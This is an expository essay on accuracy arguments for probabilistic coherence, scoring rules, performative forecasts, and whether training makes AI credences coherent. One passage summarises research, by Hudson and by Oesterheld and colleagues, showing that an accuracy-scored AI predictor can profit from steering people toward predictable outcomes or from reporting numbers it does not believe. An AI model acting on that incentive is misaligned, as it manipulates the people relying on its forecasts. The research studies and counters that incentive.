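Suppose exactly one of three options is true, and the penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between credences and truth values. Credence 1/3 in each option gives a penalty of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3, or 4/3, whichever option is true. Credence 0 in each gives a penalty of 1. So under this score, the incoherent assignment of 0 to each option dominates the coherent assignment of 1/3 to each.

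Norton generalizes the example by raising the absolute differences to various powers. An exponent of 1 gives the score just described, and an exponent of 2 gives the Brier score. The table shows which equal credences in three options have the lowest penalty under his formula.

| Exponent | Best credence in each option | Sum of the credences | Penalty in every world | Penalty for one third in each |
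|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.333 |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.414 | 1.243 | 0.343 | 0.370 |

Only the exponent 2 favors coherence. With 28 options and an exponent of 4, the best equal credences are 0.25 each, which add up to 7. As Norton emphasizes, even an exponent of 1.99 or 2.01 spoils the result, but the effect is slight. With three options and an exponent of 2.01, the best credences add up to about 1.005. A score close to the Brier score still favors nearly coherent credences, which would be good enough for most predictions about AI.

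Strict propriety excludes all the exponents except 2. It does so by tying the penalty for credence in a truth to the penalty for credence in a falsehood. Let g₁(x) be the penalty for credence x in a true proposition and g₀(x) the penalty if the proposition is false. Someone with credence p must expect the lowest penalty from reporting exactly p, so the slope of p·g₁(x) + (1 − p)·g₀(x) must be zero at x = p. This gives

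g₁′(x) = −((1 − x)/x) · g₀′(x)

Choosing g₀ therefore fixes g₁ up to an additive constant. For example, if g₀ is x³ and certainty in a truth is to have zero inaccuracy, g₁ must be ½ − (3/2)x² + x³ rather than the more natural-looking (1 − x)³. With this g₁, credences of one third in each option have a total inaccuracy of 0.444, and credences of 0.414 in each have 0.456, so the coherent credences are again less inaccurate.

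In 2002, Patrick Maher objected that Joyce's original conditions rule out the absolute-difference score without adequate justification. Norton extends the objection to strict propriety. That condition is unobjectionable in the literature it comes from, which is about getting honest reports from people whose credences are already coherent, but he thinks that using it in an argument for coherence assumes the conclusion. He points out that if someone has credences of 0.6 in both A and not-A and uses those numbers as weights, her best report under the Brier score is 0.5 and 0.5, so by those weights she does better to report coherent credences than her own.

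Joyce defended strict propriety in 2009. He called credences "modest" if, calculated from those credences themselves, some other credences have higher expected accuracy. Joyce argued that anyone with modest credences would have a reason to abandon them without any new evidence. He added that any probability distribution could be the right one in some situation. For example, someone who knows that a die is fair should have credence one sixth in each face. A good measure of inaccuracy therefore shouldn't rule out any coherent credences in advance. Together, this requirement and the objection to modest credences lead to strict propriety.

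This defense works well against the absolute-difference score. If someone knows that a spinner has an equal chance of stopping on each of three colors, the score recommends that she have credence 0 in every color, which is bizarre. Joyce called such credences logically inconsistent, because they treat every option as certainly false when one of them must be true. Norton replies that zero need not mean certainty of falsehood. In the Dempster–Shafer theory of belief functions, a rival to probability theory, a belief of zero in every option can represent complete ignorance. He also asks, much as Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew had earlier, why a measure may rule out incoherent credences in advance but not coherent ones.

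Extending the protection to incoherent credences means showing that someone who holds them expects them to be the most accurate. That requires a definition of expectation for incoherent credences, and Norton doubts that there is a good one. Pruss supplies one, which he calls a level set integral. It starts with a bet's lowest possible payoff and, for each step up to the next possible payoff, adds the size of the step times the credence that the payoff will exceed the lower level. Suppose someone has credence 0.4 in heads and 0.4 in tails, but 1 in heads or tails. She values a ticket that pays a dollar on heads at 40 cents, and a matching ticket on tails at the same price. But the two tickets together always pay a dollar, so she values the pair at a dollar and won't sell it to a bookie for 80 cents. The method works for any credences that assign 0 to impossibilities and 1 to certainties, and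 that never rank a proposition as more probable than something it entails.

A person who accepts such credences can use Joyce's own reasoning to demand a score under which *they* are never modest. Pruss shows that no score could then deliver the dominance theorem, because four claims conflict:

1. Rational people prefer an option that is better in every possible world.
2. Some incoherent credences are rational.
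3. No rational credences are modest.
4. Every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that is more accurate in every possible world.

Suppose some incoherent credences are rational, as claim 2 allows. By claim 4, a coherent rival is more accurate in every possible world, so by claim 1 their holder prefers the rival, which contradicts claim 3. Joyce gives up claim 2. His opponent can keep it and give up claim 4 by rejecting strict propriety or continuity. Scores that fit the opponent's position exist, because Pruss proves that any score that is proper for coherent credences and has an upper limit on its penalties extends to one under which none of these incoherent credences are modest either.

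Joyce's argument also needs the assumption that *every* probability distribution could be rational. Suppose a single distribution q is never rational, perhaps because it makes learning from experience impossible. Then q need not be immodest, and a scoring rule may give every incoherent set of credences the same score as q in every world. Every other distribution still has a better expected score than any alternative, calculated by its own probabilities. But no coherent credences beat q in every world, so none beat the incoherent ones in every world either.

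Pruss concludes that accuracy arguments provide only weak evidence for probabilism, which seems fair if the question is whether they should persuade a committed opponent. But strict propriety doesn't simply restate probabilism. It concerns only what coherent people expect, and a substantial theorem is needed to show that everyone else faces a sure loss.

The dispute matters much less for AI, because the effect of a training loss doesn't depend on why an engineer chose it. The Brier score is strictly proper, but log loss is strictly proper only among credences that add up to 1. If a model could give credence 1 to each of three exclusive options, its log loss would be zero whichever occurred. The logarithmic score used in the previous section avoids this problem by also penalizing credence in falsehoods. Language models avoid it when they predict text because their final step rescales the outputs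 so that the probabilities of all the possible next pieces of text add up to 1, which means the architecture, rather than the loss, ensures this part of coherence.

### The form of the argument

Alan Hájek objected in 2008 that showing incoherent credences are dominated gives no reason to prefer coherent ones if those are dominated too. This objection applies even if every condition on the score is acceptable. Joyce's 1998 theorem did not rule out that coherent credences are dominated. Predd and colleagues ruled it out for finite lists by proving that no rival to coherent credences does at least as well in every world. Pruss notes that propriety is enough to rule out a rival that does better in every world, since a coherent person would have to expect such a rival to be more accurate.

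Hájek was right to ask whether coherent credences can be dominated too. In the example of the unknown whole number, coherent credences have alternatives that are more accurate in every world. Because of cases like this, Kelley, following Pettigrew, rules out credences only if they are dominated by alternatives that are not themselves dominated.

Aaron Bronfman raised a related worry. Suppose there are many legitimate measures of inaccuracy. Each incoherent set of credences has a dominating rival on each measure, but it may be a different rival each time. Someone who cares about all the measures might then find that every available change risks making her less accurate on one of them. The forecaster with credences of 0.9 and 0.2 in a proposition and its negation faced a mild version of this problem, since her nearest coherent pair under the logarithmic score was not a sure improvement under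 the Brier score. But she can safely change to 0.85 and 0.15, which lowers both penalties whether the proposition is true or false. Her logarithmic penalty falls from 0.329 to 0.325 if it is true and from 3.91 to 3.79 if it is false.

Bronfman's worry no longer applies once a developer chooses a training loss, because that loss alone then determines which changes count as improvements. The worry can apply again if a model is trained on one score and evaluated on another, since a change that is certain to reduce the training loss may make the evaluation score worse.

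### Which worlds count

The proof requires every world on the list to obey classical logic, as Dethier stresses in *Accuracy, Probabilism, and the Insufficiency of the Alethic*. If a contradiction is true in one of the worlds, the averages of the worlds include credences that break the usual laws of probability, and those credences are no longer dominated.

Dethier argues that we can't leave worlds with true contradictions off the list merely because they are impossible. Many philosophers hold that some truths discovered by experiment are necessary, such as that water is H₂O. On this view, water is H₂O in every possible world, so leaving out all impossible worlds would mean that anyone who was less than certain of it before modern chemistry was accuracy-dominated and therefore irrational. Dethier concludes that the accuracy argument needs some account of evidence to explain why logical truths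 are special, and that the pursuit of accuracy alone can't provide one.

When a model is trained, its penalties depend on the labels in its data, so the patterns of labels play the role of the list of worlds. These labels can contradict each other. Suppose that 40% of the time the data mark A true and not-A false, 40% of the time they do the reverse, and 20% of the time they mark both as true. Under the Brier score, credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A then have the lowest average penalty. These credences are incoherent, but they are an average of the three patterns in the data, so no other credences beat them on all three. Training on such labels would therefore reward incoherence, even with a good scoring rule.

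### Credences that affect the truth

The theorem compares two sets of credences in the same world, and assumes that a person's switching from one set to the other wouldn't change that world. This is usually true, but Michael Caie constructs a case where it is false in *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013).

Let P be a proposition that is true if and only if your credence in P is below 0.5. If you have credence 0.5 in P and 1 in not-P, then P is false, and your Brier penalty is 0.5² + 0², or 0.25. A coherent pair has credence x in P and 1 − x in not-P. If x is below 0.5, P is true and the penalty is 2(1 − x)², which is more than 0.5. If x is 0.5 or higher, P is false and the penalty is 2x², which is at least 0.5. So every coherent pair has a penalty at least twice that of the incoherent pair.

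The theorem is still true here. Projecting the credences 0.5 and 1 gives 0.25 and 0.75, which lowers the penalty by 0.125 in each world considered separately. If P is false, for example, the penalty falls from 0.25 to 0.125. But if you moved to 0.25, P would become true, and the penalty would be 1.125. The improvement is guaranteed only if changing your credences doesn't change the facts they are about.

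*Epistemic Decision Theory* (Greaves 2013) describes several cases in which a person's credence affects the chance of an event. In one, Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence x that he will succeed. Any credence he adopts will match the chance, but his expected Brier penalty, x(1 − x), is zero only if he is certain that he will succeed or certain that he will fail. In another, Emily can plainly see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out with a chance of 1 − q/2, where q is her credence that the first child is there. If she believes her eyes, each of the ten has a 0.5 chance of coming out, so her lowest possible expected penalty is 10 × 0.25, or 2.5. If she is instead certain that the first child is not there, she incurs a penalty of 1 for that mistake, but she can be certain,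 and correct, that all ten will come out, which keeps her total penalty at 1.

Emily's second set of credences is coherent. Greaves's case casts doubt on whether accuracy requires people to follow their evidence, while Caie's casts doubt on whether it requires them to be coherent.

The most common reply is that both cases rely on the wrong way of evaluating beliefs. Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein argue in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (2019) that beliefs aim to fit the world, while actions aim to change it. Emily's denial is useful because it brings about a situation that is easy to be right about, but it is not a good response to the child in front of her. On this view, one should hold the world fixed and ask which credences fit it best, which is the comparison used in the dominance theorem. The reply is plausible for Emily but less satisfying in Caie's case, where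 any credence in P makes itself inaccurate, so it isn't clear what fitting the world would involve.

Training doesn't separate the accuracy a system gains by fitting the world from the accuracy it gains by changing it, so the result depends on how the training works. Suppose a learner observes whether P was true and then shifts its credences slightly toward what it observed. In Caie's case, P is true exactly when the learner's credence in P is below 0.5, so that credence rises whenever it is below 0.5, falls otherwise, and hovers around 0.5. P is then true about half the time, so the credence in not-P also settles near 0.5. The learner ends up almost coherent, with a penalty of about 0.5. A process that instead tried out whole policies and kept the one with the lowest penalty would find the incoherent pair, 0.5 in P and 1 in not-P, which has a penalty of 0.25.

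Forecasts that influence what they predict are fairly common outside philosophy. Suppose that publishing a forecast that a bank will fail with probability x makes its depositors nervous, so that the chance of failure becomes 0.42 + 0.4x. The table shows three possible forecasts.

| Forecast of failure | Forecast of no failure | Resulting chance of failure | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
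| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.420 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.360 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.328 |

The forecast of 0.7 is the only one that matches the chance it produces. But announcing certain failure has a lower expected penalty, because it makes the outcome easier to predict. The best forecast is incoherent, because its first number pushes the bank toward failure while its second matches the true chance of survival. This result requires only that the outcome respond to one of the two numbers and not the other, so no one has to construct a paradoxical proposition.

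Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules*, study this problem with AI predictors in mind. They show that when a prediction affects the outcome, the report with the best expected score generally doesn't match what the predictor believes after making it. For questions with two possible outcomes, if the prediction's influence on events is limited, one can design a scoring rule whose best reports match those beliefs as closely as desired. They prove that this is impossible for questions with more than two outcomes. They also find that predictors do report matching probabilities under objectives that treat the outcome as fixed, as the gradual learner above does.

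Ordinary pretraining meets the theorem's assumption that predictions don't affect outcomes, since people wrote the text before the model predicted it. The assumption may not hold if people act on a deployed system's forecasts and developers later train it on the results. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Rubi Hudson (2024) considers a person who chooses among actions by asking AI predictors what each would lead to. A predictor scored for accuracy has an incentive to steer that person toward the action with the most predictable results. Hudson proves that scoring several predictors against one another, so that one's gain is another's loss, removes this incentive.

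## Does being dominated create pressure to become coherent?

The dominance theorem guarantees that a better set of credences exists, but not that anything will move a system toward it. In training, that movement would have to come from gradient descent, the method used to train nearly all modern neural networks. Gradient descent repeatedly changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, by a small step in the direction that reduces the average penalty fastest. Under favorable conditions, it can't stop at incoherent credences.

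### A downhill direction from every incoherent point

A scoring rule is convex in the credences if the penalty for a mixture of two sets of credences is never higher than the same mixture of their penalties. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both convex. Let S(f, w) be the penalty for credences f in world w. Suppose that f is incoherent and that g beats it by at least δ in every world. Then for any fraction t between 0 and 1,

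S((1 − t)f + tg, w) ≤ (1 − t)S(f, w) + tS(g, w)

≤ S(f, w) − tδ

The first line follows from convexity and the second from dominance, so moving any part of the way from f toward g lowers the penalty in every world. The data determine only how much each world counts toward the average, so the average penalty also falls, whatever the data are. This means f is not a minimum, and gradient descent won't stop there.

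In 2017, De Bona and Staffel proved a closely related result for people who can't be fully coherent. Moving any part of the way toward the nearest coherent credences makes a person less incoherent and more accurate in every world. It also reduces the largest loss a bookmaker can guarantee. That loss is a distance from the coherent set, so moving a tenth of the way cuts it by at least a tenth.

A learner that stores a separate number for each proposition shows the effect. After each observation, it moves every number a tenth of the way toward the truth value, which is a step of gradient descent under the Brier score. Suppose it starts with 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A. If A turns out true, the numbers become 0.64 and 0.54, and if A turns out false, they become 0.54 and 0.64. Either way, their sum falls from 1.2 to 1.18. After 22 observations, the sum is about 1.02, no matter what the observations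 were.

The argument relies mainly on strict propriety, though convexity makes it shorter. Suppose A is true in a fraction a of cases, and let g₀(x) be the penalty for credence x in a falsehood, as before. Strict propriety ties the penalty for credence in a truth to g₀, so the slope of the average penalty is g₀′(x)(x − a)/x. This is positive when x is above a and negative when x is below it, so training pulls each credence toward the observed frequency. Frequencies counted in a single set of cases are always coherent, so the learner becomes coherent by fitting one proposition at a time, without comparing A with not-A.

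### What the argument takes for granted

The stored-number learner meets three conditions that a real system may not. It can change its credences in any combination that improves its score, the score covers every proposition in the same cases, and changing these credences doesn't make anything else worse.

A model that ignores the word "not" fails to meet the first condition. It has a single adjustable number, t, which is its credence in both A and not-A. Suppose that A is true 70% of the time, and that nine questions in ten are about A and one in ten is about not-A. The average Brier penalty is lowest when t is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.66. The model's credences in A and not-A then add up to 1.32, which is far from coherent. With the same weighting of questions, credences of 0.63 and 0.37 would have a lower penalty whether or not A is true, but the model can't produce them with any value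 of t. Gradient descent stops at 0.66 because reducing the penalty further would require different credences in A and not-A. Large networks are far more flexible, but they too may lack a parameter setting that corrects one particular inconsistency without changing anything else.

The second condition fails if the questions about A and those about not-A come from different sources. If A is true in 70% of the cases in one source, and not-A is true in 40% of the cases in another, then a model scored this way does best with credences of 0.7 in A and 0.4 in not-A. Adding the penalties for both propositions in the same case would reveal the incoherence, but nobody computes that total. Pretraining on text may well be like this, since its loss applies only to the words that actually come next.

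Training can also leave some propositions out of the score. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* describes ten runs that trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on yes-or-no questions about facts. The model's accuracy on new facts rose from 55% to 83%, but it became less coherent on a pattern that the training did not score, triples such as "X is higher than Y", "Y is higher than Z" and "X is higher than Z". On these triples, the average arbitrage profit, meaning the largest guaranteed Dutch-book gain per unit staked, rose from 0.004 to 0.020, though both figures are small.

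*The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* addresses the third condition, arguing that thinkers with limited resources often have to give up accuracy to become more coherent. One of its examples is judging which of two cities is larger. A well-studied shortcut, "take the best", checks cues such as whether a city has an airport or is a national capital, starting with the most reliable, and stops at the first cue that favors one of the cities. This method never produces a cycle of judgments, but it always judges the city favored by the top cue to be larger, even if every other cue points the other way. A natural improvement is to continue until one city is ahead by two cues. The table gives three cities' scores on five cues, with higher scores suggesting a larger city.

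| Cue, most reliable first | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The improved method rates A larger than B, because A loses the second cue but wins the last three. It also rates B larger than C. But it rates C larger than A, because the comparison ends after two cues, with C ahead by two. The extra cues, which plausibly make the individual judgments more accurate, also make this cycle possible.

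This seems to conflict with the dominance theorem. Suppose someone using the method has credence 0.8 in each of the three judgments. At most two of them can be true, so the credences should add up to at most 2, but they add up to 2.4. Lowering each to 2/3 reduces the Brier penalty by at least 0.053, whatever the sizes of the cities. The paper answers that the theorem compares credences regardless of how they were formed, while the tradeoff is between methods of forming them. To make the correction, a thinker has to remember which earlier comparisons bear on the current one, and that effort could have gone into examining more cues. The paper relies on constructed examples and doesn't measure how often the tradeoff occurs, so it shows that the third condition can fail but not that it usually does.

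### How strong is the pressure?

Even where all three conditions hold, the guaranteed gain from becoming coherent may be tiny. Under the Brier score, a forecaster with credence 0.51 in both A and not-A lowers her penalty by only 0.0002 if she moves to 0.5 in each. Learning a little about the world usually improves the score more. If A is true in 60% of similar cases, a forecaster who moves from 0.5 in each to 0.51 in A and 0.49 in not-A lowers her expected penalty by 0.0038, which is nineteen times as much for the same 0.01 change in each credence.

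If reducing incoherence carries a penalty, optimization can stop before a learner becomes fully coherent. Suppose a learner's two credences sum to 1 + e, and each unit of reduction in the excess e carries a penalty of c. Removing the whole excess would improve the Brier score by e²/2, so a slight reduction improves it by e per unit. This improvement outweighs the penalty only while e is greater than c, so optimization stops with an excess of c remaining. If c is 0.02, credences of 0.51 and 0.51 stay as they are.

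Betting losses would give a different result, because they are proportional to the excess. If a bettor faces a bookmaker on every question, with one-dollar stakes, removing all incoherence is worthwhile as long as it costs less than a dollar per unit of excess. The pressure to remove small inconsistencies is therefore much stronger where a bookmaker exists.

The penalty for incoherence also depends on the score. For credences of 0.51 in both A and not-A, the logarithmic penalty is about 0.0004, twice the Brier penalty. The difference is much larger near 0 and 1. Credences of 0.01 in A and 0.97 in not-A sum to 0.98, and the logarithmic penalty for this incoherence is about 0.0055, 27 times the Brier penalty. Training on a logarithmic score should therefore do more to remove inconsistencies about rare events, if the training covers both propositions.

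These small amounts are also the most that any change can guarantee. Let g be the projection of f onto the coherent set, and let h be any other rival. Since g is coherent, it is a weighted average of the worlds. Under those weights, strict propriety implies that h's average penalty is at least as high as g's, so h's average advantage over f is at most d(g, f). An advantage that holds in every world can't be greater than the average advantage. The distance from f to the coherent set is therefore exactly the largest gain in accuracy that the forecaster could be guaranteed.

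This gives a precise but limited sense in which it is better to be closer to coherence. The less incoherent of two forecasters forgoes a smaller *guaranteed* gain in accuracy, but she may still be the less accurate of the two. Philosophers who call her more rational need the further principle that forgoing a smaller guaranteed gain is a smaller fault. This principle is intuitive, but there is no conclusive argument for it.

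A training loss measures only the total penalty, and incoherence may account for very little of it. Suppose A is true in 90% of cases and a model starts with a credence of 0.5 in both A and not-A. If it learns about A faster than about sentences containing "not", its credences may at some point be 0.9 in A and 0.4 in not-A. Its expected penalty has then fallen from 0.50 to 0.27, but its credences now sum to 1.3 instead of 1. Further training on not-A would remove the excess, but a developer who stopped at this point would have a model that is both more accurate and less coherent than the original.

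### The cost of computing coherence

Computer scientists study coherence checking as probabilistic satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any probability distribution agrees with the probabilities assigned to a list of logical formulas. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) traces the problem to George Boole and notes that, by de Finetti's Dutch-book theorem, it is equivalent to testing for coherence. The problem is difficult because the number of possible worlds can double with each additional basic proposition. With 300 basic propositions, there can be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ worlds, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

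Checking whether credences are coherent is NP-complete, and *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) contains a short proof. A coherent list of k credences is a weighted average of worlds, and Carathéodory's theorem implies that k + 1 worlds are enough. Anyone who has those worlds and their weights can verify the answer quickly, so the problem is in NP. It is also at least as hard as ordinary satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a set of formulas can all be true together, which is the special case where every probability is 1. No known algorithm solves all such problems in time that grows only polynomially with their size. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* adds that checking coherence remains NP-complete even for some kinds of formulas whose ordinary satisfiability is easy to decide.

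A system can be coherent with little computation if it doesn't have to be accurate. For example, it could store 100 possible worlds and take as its credence in any formula the fraction of those worlds in which the formula is true. Its credences would always be coherent, and it could compute them quickly. But it would have credence 0 in anything that happens in none of the 100 worlds, including many things that happen once in a thousand cases.

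The computational difficulty comes from combining coherence with reasonable caution. If a coherent system has credence 1 only in logical truths, its credence in a formula reveals whether the formula is a logical truth, and determining that is as hard as deciding satisfiability. So unless a fast algorithm for NP-complete problems exists, a system that answers every such question quickly must sometimes be incoherent or certain of something that could be false. This is a worst-case result, so a system may still be coherent and cautious about most of the questions people actually ask.

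The problem is worse in mathematics. If the possible worlds are those in which the axioms of arithmetic hold, coherence requires credence 1 in every theorem, including those that nobody has proved. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard that a reasoner can meet without knowing every theorem. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market for logical statements. The reasoner meets the standard if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The paper also gives an algorithm that meets the standard. The algorithm often learns to predict patterns among logical statements long before it could check them individually, and where the truth values look random, it learns to use suitable statistics.

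The standard allows incoherence on any particular day, but requires it to shrink toward zero over time. Suppose the price of a statement and the price of its negation both stayed at 60 cents forever. A trader could sell one ticket on each every day for a sure profit of 20 cents. The total profit would have no upper limit, which the standard forbids. The same argument rules out a lasting gap of any fixed size. However, the standard sets no deadline for closing the gap, and a computable algorithm isn't necessarily fast. Logical induction shows that a bounded reasoner can become coherent in the limit, but it doesn't show how coherent a given AI system will be after a given amount of training.

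Another way to weaken coherence is to require it only within small groups of propositions. In the three-cities example, any two of the judgments can have credence 0.8 without incoherence, but all three cannot. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* arranges such requirements in a ladder, where a system reaches rung k if no trader can be sure of a profit from bets on at most k propositions connected by known rules of inference. For any fixed k, the time needed to check this grows only polynomially with the number of propositions, but it can still be long, since a thousand propositions contain 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples.

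The ladder strengthens the case for pressure toward coherence because reaching even a lower rung improves accuracy. The credences that satisfy a given rung form a convex region containing every possible world, so the right-angle argument for projections applies to that region as it does to the coherent set. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* shows that projecting onto any rung lowers the Brier penalty in every world by at least the square of the distance moved. A learner can therefore get some of the guaranteed improvement by fixing simple conflicts, without solving the NP-complete problem. The remaining conflicts will tend to be those that involve many propositions and are hardest to find. This fits Arbital's prediction, which covers only incoherence that a system can eliminate "at a reasonable computational cost".

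### The parallel debate about exploitation

Writers on AI have argued for years about a similar question, whether agents that are vulnerable to exploitation will change. They have mostly discussed preferences like those of the traveler who pays for taxis in a circle. Some conclude that advanced AI will have coherent preferences and will therefore pursue goals consistently. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that coherence alone implies nothing about behavior, because even a creature that twitches on the ground maximizes a utility function that values exactly those twitches.

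Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that coherence depends on what happens inside the agent. Two parked cars look the same from outside, but the couple in one is happy to sit and talk, while the couple in the other can't agree on where to drive. The second car is more likely to move, once the couple agrees. Similarly, an agent whose internal preferences conflict may have a reason to change even if an observer could rationalize everything it has done so far.

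Grace describes three ways incoherence might lead to change. The agent may notice the problem and reform itself, the process that produces the agent may favor more coherent versions, or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. All three could apply to credences. A system might notice that its probabilities add up to 1.2, training might reduce the excess, or customers might prefer a forecasting service whose answers are consistent with each other. Gradient descent is an especially clear case of the second route because it doesn't require the system to notice the problem.

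But Grace says the strength of these incentives is unknown. Hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution have not made humans coherent. In the Allais paradox, a pair of decisions between gambles, many people still make choices that no utility function can represent. Grace also points out that engineers have built computers that quickly do things evolution took that long to achieve, so the human case is weak evidence about AI.

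Critics of the exploitation argument ask who would exploit a powerful system. An exploiter would have to know the system's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and control the goods to be traded. Such people might exist in financial markets, but it isn't clear that a system that learned to avoid losses there would become coherent about everything else. An accuracy penalty doesn't require an exploiter, but a similar objection applies, because the penalty affects training only if someone scores the whole set of propositions.

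The critics also doubt that coherence gives much protection. They argue that most real exploitation relies on false information, greater knowledge or superior force, and that a perfectly coherent agent is vulnerable to all of these. Effort spent on coherence might be better spent on understanding the stock market. This objection applies almost unchanged to accuracy. In the comparison, a little knowledge produced a gain of 0.0038, while coherence produced a gain of 0.0002. The objection that coherence takes too much computation also applies, although it weakens as computing becomes cheaper.

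Successful organizations provide some evidence that competition can leave incoherence in place. Company boards vote by majority, which can produce cyclic preferences, yet companies under intense competition keep doing so. Majority voting can also make a board's beliefs inconsistent. If one director accepts both A and B, a second accepts only A and a third accepts only B, the board accepts A, accepts B and rejects their conjunction. Either the harm from such inconsistencies is small or voting has advantages that outweigh it.

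One of the strongest objections concerns incomplete preferences. An agent might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none after someone adds a dollar to the egg. It could then trade the egg and the dollar for the album, trade the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar worse off. But it can avoid all losses of this kind, and keep its incomplete preferences, by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. A bettor with incoherent credences can similarly protect herself by remembering her earlier bets and refusing any new bet that would complete a Dutch book.

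Refusing bets doesn't change a forecaster's penalty under an accuracy score. She could instead decline to have a precise credence. For example, she might pay up to 40 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, but sell one only for 70 cents or more. As *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* notes, such ranges protect her from a sure loss as long as some coherent credences fit inside them. But a model can't give a range if its training loss requires a single number for every question.

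Several other objections apply to preferences but are much weaker for credences. Philosophers have guaranteed-loss arguments for some axioms of expected utility theory but not for continuity, which concerns trade-offs between small risks and large rewards, whereas the dominance theorem covers all the laws of probability for any finite list of propositions. An agent with cyclic preferences may also regard making its successor coherent as a loss, because the successor will act against one of those preferences. Grace is unsure whether an incoherent agent should, by its own standards, want to become coherent, but that doubt doesn't matter in training, because the standard comes from outside the system.

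A system may also be coherent on familiar topics but incoherent on new ones, because no developer can train it on every possible question. Sufficiently varied training might teach it a general method that carries over to new questions, but the gradient argument doesn't guarantee this. Developers might even want some incoherence, for example if they don't know how to combine several moral theories and let different theories decide different cases. Similarly, a training signal can reward incoherent credences, as contradictory labels do.

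A version of Shah's objection applies here too, because almost any set of answers is compatible with coherence if an analyst may treat each rewording of a question as a new proposition. A model that gives 0.7 to "Will it rain?" and 0.5 to "Is rain coming?" is incoherent only if the two questions mean the same thing and both numbers are its credences.

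## Which probabilities in a language model count as its credences?

A language model's probabilities for text are always coherent, even before training. The network's last step, softmax, turns its scores for the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) into probabilities that add up to 1. By the chain rule, the probability of a longer string is then the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it.

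Suppose, after "Tomorrow will be", a model gives a probability of 0.4 to "very" and 0.6 to "quite". After "very" it gives 0.7 to "wet" and 0.3 to "dry", and after "quite" it gives 0.2 to "wet" and 0.8 to "dry".

| Continuation | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| very wet | 0.4 × 0.7 | 0.28 |
| very dry | 0.4 × 0.3 | 0.12 |
| quite wet | 0.6 × 0.2 | 0.12 |
| quite dry | 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.48 |

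The four probabilities add up to 1, and the second word is "wet" with probability 0.40 and "dry" with probability 0.60. Any other starting numbers would also give coherent probabilities, because each step only divides up the probability that reached it. A network with random parameters therefore assigns probabilities to text that are as coherent as those of the best model.

Suppose someone asks the model, in separate conversations, how likely A is and how likely not-A is. After the first question, the model gives the answer "70%" a probability of 0.9. After the second, it gives "40%" a probability of 0.8. These probabilities for text don't violate the laws of probability, because they are for continuations of different conversations. But 70% and 40% are incoherent as credences in A and not-A. If a model's credences are its probabilities for text, the prediction that capable systems will be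 coherent is trivially true. The prediction is informative only if it concerns some other quantity.

### Five candidates

Researchers have tried several ways of getting from a model's workings to a credence in a proposition. Each has its own form of incoherence.

| Candidate | Credence of 0.7 in A | Incoherent if also |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of answering "yes" | "Yes" has probability 0.7 after "Is A true?" | "Yes" has probability 0.4 after "Is not-A true?" |
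| Stated number | The model writes "70%" for A | It writes "40%" for not-A |
| Frequency over repeated samples | The model affirms A in 70 of 100 conversations | It affirms not-A in 40 of 100 |
| Quantity read from internal activations | A separate program computes 0.7 from the network's activity on A | The program computes 0.4 for not-A |
| Value implied by choices | The model pays up to 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if A is true | It pays up to 40 cents for the same ticket on not-A |

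One model can be coherent by one of these measures and incoherent by another. In a simple case from Goldstein's *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, A and B cannot both be true, and "yes" has a probability of 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.8 for "A or B", which is coherent. But if the software always picks the most probable answer (greedy selection), the output is always "no" for A, "no" for B and "yes" for "A or B", which is incoherent.

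In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) ask whether any such measure captures a real credence. They argue that researchers who attribute confidence to models usually mean it literally. Many of these researchers want models to be honest about their own uncertainty rather than imitate a well-calibrated person. Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences, because credences might explain abilities such as finding a route through a simulated space and then describing it. But they call the evidence inconclusive, because statistical patterns in language might explain the same abilities. They are more doubtful about the methods for measuring credences, which could give wrong answers even if the credences exist.

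### The probability of "yes"

Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence in p using its probabilities for the next words after "Is it the case that p?". They add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, such as "yes" and "yeah", and divide by the total probability of assenting or dissenting. If assent has a probability of 0.6, dissent 0.2 and evasive answers 0.2, the credence is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. This definition does not guarantee coherence. When asked about not-p, the model might assent with probability 0.4 and dissent with probability 0.4, which gives a credence of 0.5, so its credences in p and not-p would sum to 1.25 instead of 1. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately allow this because they regard coherence as a standard that credences can fail to meet.

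Keeling and Street consider almost the same formula and reject it because it ignores answers like "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the proposition. They see no obvious way to combine a 70% chance of "yes" with a 12% chance of "probably" into one number. Hofweber and colleagues leave out answers that comment on the model's own certainty. They want to ask whether "I am certain" goes with a high credence, which would be harder to answer if such answers counted toward the credence.

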